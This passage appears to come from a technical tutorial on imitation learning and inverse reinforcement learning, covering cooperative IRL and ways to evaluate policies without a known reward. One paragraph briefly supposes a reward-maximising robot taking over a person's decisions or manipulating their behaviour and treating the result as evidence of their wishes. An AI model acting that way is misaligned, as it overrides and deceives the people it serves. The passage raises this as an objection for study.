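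At a temperature of 0.001, the first two models reached a rating of around 1500, well above anyone in their training data. The third did not surpass the players it was trained on. For the first model, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning rose by 2.15 percentage points on average, and most of the gain came from a small number of positions. This fits the idea that weak players lose mainly through occasional blunders that other players would avoid.

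The third model probably failed because stronger players' choices vary less. Zhang and colleagues found that the variety of moves in common positions fell as the rating limit rose. They suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a 1500 player who makes random errors, but that a 1500 player does not resemble a 2000 player in the same way. Averaging removes errors that players don't share, but it can't produce a good move that hardly any of them would find.

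### Helping instead of copying

If a robot infers a reward from a person who fetches coffee every morning and then adopts that reward, it will want coffee for itself. The owner wants it to bring coffee. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore give the robot one fixed goal, to maximise the person's reward, and leave it to find out what that reward is. They call this cooperative inverse reinforcement learning and define it as a game with two players:

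1. Chance draws a starting state and a parameter θ, which determines the person's reward. The person sees θ and the robot doesn't, but both know how likely each value was.
2. At each step, both see the state and choose an action.
3. The next state depends on both actions, and each player sees what the other did.
4. The person's reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), counts as the score for both players, where a_H and a_R are their actions.

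The person and the robot share a score, so the person has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, although neither goal appears in the rules. The robot can ask which button makes steam, or try to make coffee under supervision. It needs to remember only the current state and the probability it assigns to each value of θ.

In this game, an expert who acts normally isn't always the best teacher. Suppose the person with θ = 0.52 makes one item or pair of items while the robot watches, and the robot then works alone. The person would normally make two paperclips. If the robot initially considered all values of θ equally likely, it would then know only that θ is above 0.5, so it would plan for the average, 0.75, and make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If the person makes one of each instead, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. This loses 0.04 on the person's items but gains 3.2 on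 the robot's. Making one of each is better whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.446 and 0.554.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also compared normal and instructive demonstrations on a grid, using 500 randomly chosen rewards. The normal demonstrator went straight to the best place and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the grid. The instructive demonstrator also visited other good places, and the robot lost less reward afterwards. This suggests people have a reason to teach this way, but the demonstrators were algorithms, so the experiment doesn't show that people do.

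The theory computes the best pair of policies for the robot and the person, but only the robot can be programmed to follow its policy. A robot that expects skilful teaching may misread a person who is just making coffee, or who makes mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that the robot and the person would have to arrive at matching policies on their own, and leave this problem open.

Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) offer a partial reply in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They modify the Bellman update to use the fact that the person knows everything in the game. This lets the robot plan with exponentially less computation and removes the need to assume that the person is rational. In the larger games that this made solvable, the person still taught and the robot still interpreted the person's actions as teaching.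 But the robot needs some model of how the person acts, and Armstrong and Mindermann's argument applies to that model too.

Their argument also leads to the objection that if a person's decisions collect less reward than the best possible ones, a robot that maximises the person's reward gains by taking those decisions over. The robot might also change what the person does and then count the new behaviour as evidence of what the person wants, like an advertiser who manipulates someone into buying a product and concludes that they wanted it. One reply is that most people value making their own decisions, so taking control would lower their reward. The robot can learn this only if its set of possible rewards includes the value of deciding for oneself, which Armstrong and Mindermann say their formalism cannot yet express.

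## Checking the result without a reward

A designer who has trained several policies has to choose one and decide whether it is good enough to use. In most of the experiments described so far, the researchers judged policies by a reward that they knew and the learner didn't, but in an MDP\R the designer doesn't know the reward either.

Researchers often also use the hidden reward to choose a method's settings, such as its learning rate or network size. *A Comparison of Imitation Learning Algorithms for Bimanual Manipulation* (2024), for example, tested each combination of settings ten times during training and kept the one whose best test had the highest average reward. In *Hyperparameter Selection for Imitation Learning* (2021), Hussenot, Andrychowicz and colleagues object that a user who had such a reward could train on it directly, without imitating anyone.

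A score from a hidden reward shows that a method can learn a task with good settings, but not that a user could find those settings. Hussenot and colleagues trained more than 10,000 agents on nine simulated control tasks, using cloning, a relative of GAIL and a third method. They simulated users who try 25 settings and pick one without seeing the reward. On four robot-hand tasks, including opening a door and hammering a nail, all three methods scored clearly lower than when the reward was used to pick the settings. Borrowing settings from a task with a known reward was also unreliable. With settings that suited it on a one-legged hopping robot, the GAIL-like method got only 8% of the way from random behaviour to the expert's level at opening a door.

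Reporting the highest of many scores also overstates how well a policy performs. In *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) trained policies for simulated robot arms on human demonstrations. They tested up to 40 saved versions of each policy, with 50 runs per version, and reported the best result. If all 40 versions had a true success rate of 80%, the best would score about 91% on average, by luck alone. Testing the chosen version again on fresh runs removes this error.

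### Prediction error on held-out demonstrations

The easiest check is to keep some demonstrations out of training and measure how well the learner predicts the expert's actions in them. This requires no simulator or robot, but it tests the learner only in states the expert visited, so it misses errors that build up when the learner acts on its own.

Mandlekar and colleagues found that choosing the policy with the lowest prediction loss on held-out demonstrations can select almost the worst one available. When a robot arm had to put a square nut on a rod, the best saved version of the policy succeeded 80.7% of the time, and the version with the lowest loss succeeded 2.7% of the time. When two arms had to pass a hammer between them, the figures were 64.0% and 0.7%. The researchers had held out 30% of the demonstrations, so a shortage of test data doesn't explain the result. The loss was lowest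 early in training, and success kept rising while the loss got worse. In a similar experiment with less held-out data, the last saved version succeeded 74.0% of the time on the nut task and 59.3% on the hammer task.

In *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, Cowling (2026) found a failure on a cheap real arm that held-out demonstrations can't contain. Cowling trained four kinds of policy on 12 to 200 demonstrations of dropping a green ball into a basket, then compared their prediction errors with the results of 930 runs on the arm. The policy with the lowest error, a diffusion model, succeeded in 3 of 110 runs. In 96% of its runs, the arm never left its resting position. The demonstrator always moved, so no recording shows an arm that fails to start. The recordings also began with an idle moment in which staying still was the correct prediction. When Cowling cut these moments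 from the training data, success rose from 5% to 49%.

Part of that ranking is an artefact, because errors grow with distance into the future and Cowling scored the diffusion model 24 steps ahead but another policy 100 steps ahead. Two pretrained policies, SmolVLA and π0.5, allow a fairer comparison because both predict 50 steps. After 200 demonstrations their errors were almost equal (4.98 and 5.11), but SmolVLA succeeded in 38% of runs and π0.5 in 73%. In the runs where the arm moved, they succeeded 71% and 73% of the time. This suggests that prediction error can track skill without indicating whether the arm will move, though the evidence comes from one task on one arm.

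An average also doesn't show where the errors occur. In *RACE*, Kim, Nah and Lee (2026) added noise to a trained policy in two ways, each of which raised its average action error by about 2.5%. Spreading the noise evenly over the run lowered the success rate by 4 percentage points, while concentrating it on the moment when the robot aligned a lid with a box lowered the rate by 40 points.

Their RACE score is meant to correct for this. An action scores 1 if it differs from the expert's by no more than successful runs tend to differ from one another in similar states, and less otherwise. At each step, RACE multiplies together all the scores so far, and it then averages these running products over the run. Suppose policy A scores 1, 1, 0.1, 1, 1 over five steps and policy B scores 0.8 at every step. A has the higher plain average, 0.82 against 0.80. But A's running products are 1, 1, 0.1, 0.1,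 0.1, which average 0.46, while B's average 0.54. RACE therefore ranks B higher, on the view that A's large error would take it out of the expert's states, so its accuracy afterward means little.

In eight simulated two-handed tasks, Kim and colleagues ranked 12 saved versions of the policy from each training run. Ranking by plain action error never put the best version first, and its rank correlation with success was −0.22 (1 would be a perfect ranking). The correlation was 0.52 for the training loss on held-out demonstrations and 0.83 for RACE, with RACE's settings chosen separately for each task. Across all the tests, sharing one group of settings lowered RACE's average correlation from 0.80 to 0.69, which is probably closer to what a user would get without success rates to tune on. RACE also only ranks policies, so it doesn't show whether the top one is good.

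Prediction error remains useful for catching broken training runs and, in Cowling's experiments, for deciding when to stop training, but the designer has to choose the right error to measure. The diffusion model's training loss on held-out demonstrations was lowest at the first saved version and rose to between 3.5 and 5.1 times that value, while the error in the actions the model produced fell by up to 29%. The loss measures how well the network repairs a deliberately corrupted recording, which is a different task from choosing an action.

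### Totals from simulated runs

With a simulator, the designer can test whether the learner's feature expectations match the expert's by running the learner thousands of times and comparing their feature totals. This requires a list of features and some expert runs that the learner didn't train on.

The expert's totals are usually less certain than the learner's. Suppose the expert averages 0.6 close passes per trip over 25 recorded trips, with a standard deviation of 1. The standard error of that average is 0.2, so a learner that averages 0.8 over 10,000 simulated trips may be no worse than the expert.

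A match also means little if the learner trained on the same totals. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm used all 15 of its highway features in training. The number of lane changes would have been a harder test, because a driver who swerves between lanes every few seconds can still spend 60% of the time in the right lane. Comparing how much the totals vary from run to run is also useful, since averages can match when no single run resembles the expert's.

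Hussenot and colleagues compared all the states that the learner and the expert visited. They rescaled every coordinate to vary by the same amount and computed the Wasserstein distance between the two collections of states. Of the measures they tried, this was the best guide to the hidden reward. When they used it to choose both the method and the settings, the resulting policies did about as well as the expert on average. The distance does not depend on the order of events, and camera images would first have to be converted into suitable numbers. Since every coordinate counts equally, the distance can also be small when the learner gets the most important one wrong.

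### A newly trained classifier

A classifier trained to tell the expert's runs from the learner's can detect differences that nobody thought to list. The designer trains it on half of the runs and tests it on the other half, with equal numbers from the expert and the learner in each half. If its test accuracy is a, the total variation distance between the two distributions of runs is at least 2a − 1, apart from sampling error. For example, an accuracy of 60% means a distance of at least 0.2.

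This test compares occupancy if the classifier sees single states and actions, and the distribution of runs if it sees complete runs. For example, the delivery driver uses either fast roads all day or slow roads all day, while the learner tosses a new coin to choose the road for each leg. A classifier that sees one leg at a time can't beat 50% accuracy, but one that sees whole days can reach 75%, because only the learner ever mixes fast and slow roads in a day.

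An accuracy of 50% may mean only that the classifier is weak or had too few runs to learn from. A high accuracy doesn't show that the learner is worse, either. For example, if only the human recordings begin with an idle moment, a classifier can use that alone to separate them perfectly from the learner's runs. The classifier left over from adversarial training is a poor substitute for a new one. Hussenot and colleagues found that choosing settings by the reward learned during training usually gave worse results than choosing them by action error. For the GAIL-like method, they suggest this is because the reward keeps changing, which makes scores from different runs hard to compare.

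### Blind comparison and inspection

People can judge whether a difference between the learner and the expert matters. In a blind comparison, judges watch pairs of runs from the same starting state, one by the expert and one by the learner, in random order and without labels. The judges can try to identify the expert's run, which tests how similar the two are, or pick the better run, which tests something closer to the return. If they prefer the learner in 50 of 100 independent pairs, the true rate of preference probably lies between 40% and 60%, so detecting a small difference takes many more pairs.

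Judges miss whatever a recording doesn't show, such as harm to a patient a week after a wrong dose. They may also have tastes the designer doesn't share, such as a preference for long replies, and Hussenot and colleagues warn that biased judgements lead to biased policies. If one panel chooses among dozens of candidates, the winner may be the policy that best suits the panel's biases, so a different panel should do the final comparison. Even simple verdicts need checking. Cowling's labels recorded only how each run ended, yet 27 of 1,340 had to be corrected against the camera recordings.

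Inspection requires only the candidate policies, a way to run them and someone who knows the task. Abbeel and Ng chose their highway driving policies this way, and with 15 features they never had to examine more than 16 policies. Watching each policy separately also reveals behavior that a mixture hides. For example, anyone who watched the courier robot's policy A would soon notice that it never picks anything up.

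The inspector applies their own standard, which helps when nobody can write that standard down but makes the result hard to repeat. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm closely matched driving styles with a person choosing the final policy, and an automatic choice might have done worse. Someone who watches for only a few minutes will also probably miss a failure that happens once in a thousand runs.

### How many clean runs are enough

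Suppose a policy fails seriously in a fraction p of independent runs. The chance of seeing no failure in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

p = 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n clean runs. With 300 clean runs, the policy could still fail 1% of the time, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. Showing that the rate is no higher than 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean runs. A single failure among the 300 raises the bound from 1% to about 1.6%.

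The calculation relies on several assumptions that are easy to break:

- The runs must be independent and resemble real use. Driving the same empty road 300 times tells the designer little about traffic. In Cowling's study, one group of policies moved the arm in 2 of 50 runs under ordinary room lighting and in 16 of 50 under brighter light.
- Someone has to notice every failure. If reviewers catch only half of them, 300 apparently clean runs leave a bound of 2%.
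- The designer must choose the policy before the runs begin. Out of 20 policies that each fail 1% of the time, about one will get through 300 runs cleanly, and picking that one doesn't make it safer.

A simulator makes 30,000 runs practical, but the resulting bound of 0.01% applies only to failures in the simulator. If the simulator has no ice, none of its runs will include a skid on ice. Small errors in its transition probabilities also add up, and an error of 0.001 per step could make a failure during a 100-step run almost 10 percentage points more likely in reality. Simulated runs are therefore better for finding failures than for ruling them out, and Kim and colleagues advise that the candidates RACE selects also be tested in real use. For a single reply from a language model, the simulation is exact, so each run counts as a real one, provided that the prompts resemble those of real users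 and someone can recognise a harmful reply.

### From symptom to cause

A failed run often doesn't show why it failed. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, give the example of a gripper that closes without securing a cup. The robot may have had an outdated estimate of the cup's position, chosen an unsuitable grip or moved too late. The causes in the table are therefore places to start looking.

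| Symptom | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Low prediction error, but runs start well and then go wrong | Small errors lead to states that no demonstration covers | Record recoveries, or ask the expert what to do in the learner's own states |
| Low prediction error, but the learner never starts or gets stuck | Idle stretches in the demonstrations | Cut them out, and count failures to start separately |
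| Held-out loss rises while runs improve | The loss measures something other than the chosen actions | Measure the error of the actions, and test later versions |
| Averages match, but single runs are erratic | A mixture of very different policies, or an expert who remembers earlier choices | Inspect each policy separately, and add the earlier choices to the state |
| Totals match, but judges clearly prefer the expert | A feature missing from the list | Ask the judges what they noticed, and add it |
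| A classifier succeeds easily, but judges see no difference | A quirk of the recordings, or a difference too subtle to see | Remove the quirk and train a new classifier |
| No policy reaches the expert's totals, even in simulation | The expert sees or can do more than the learner | Record what the expert sees. If the expert is a program, try training it with extra motor noise, which made experts easier to copy in tests by Song and colleagues |
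| Good simulated runs, but poor real ones | An inaccurate simulator, or conditions that differ from the recordings | Replay real actions in the simulator, and vary the lighting and starting positions |
| Repeated training on the same data gives very different success rates | Too few test runs, or training that sometimes fails | Test each policy more often before choosing. Five successes in ten runs fit any true rate from about 24% to 76% |
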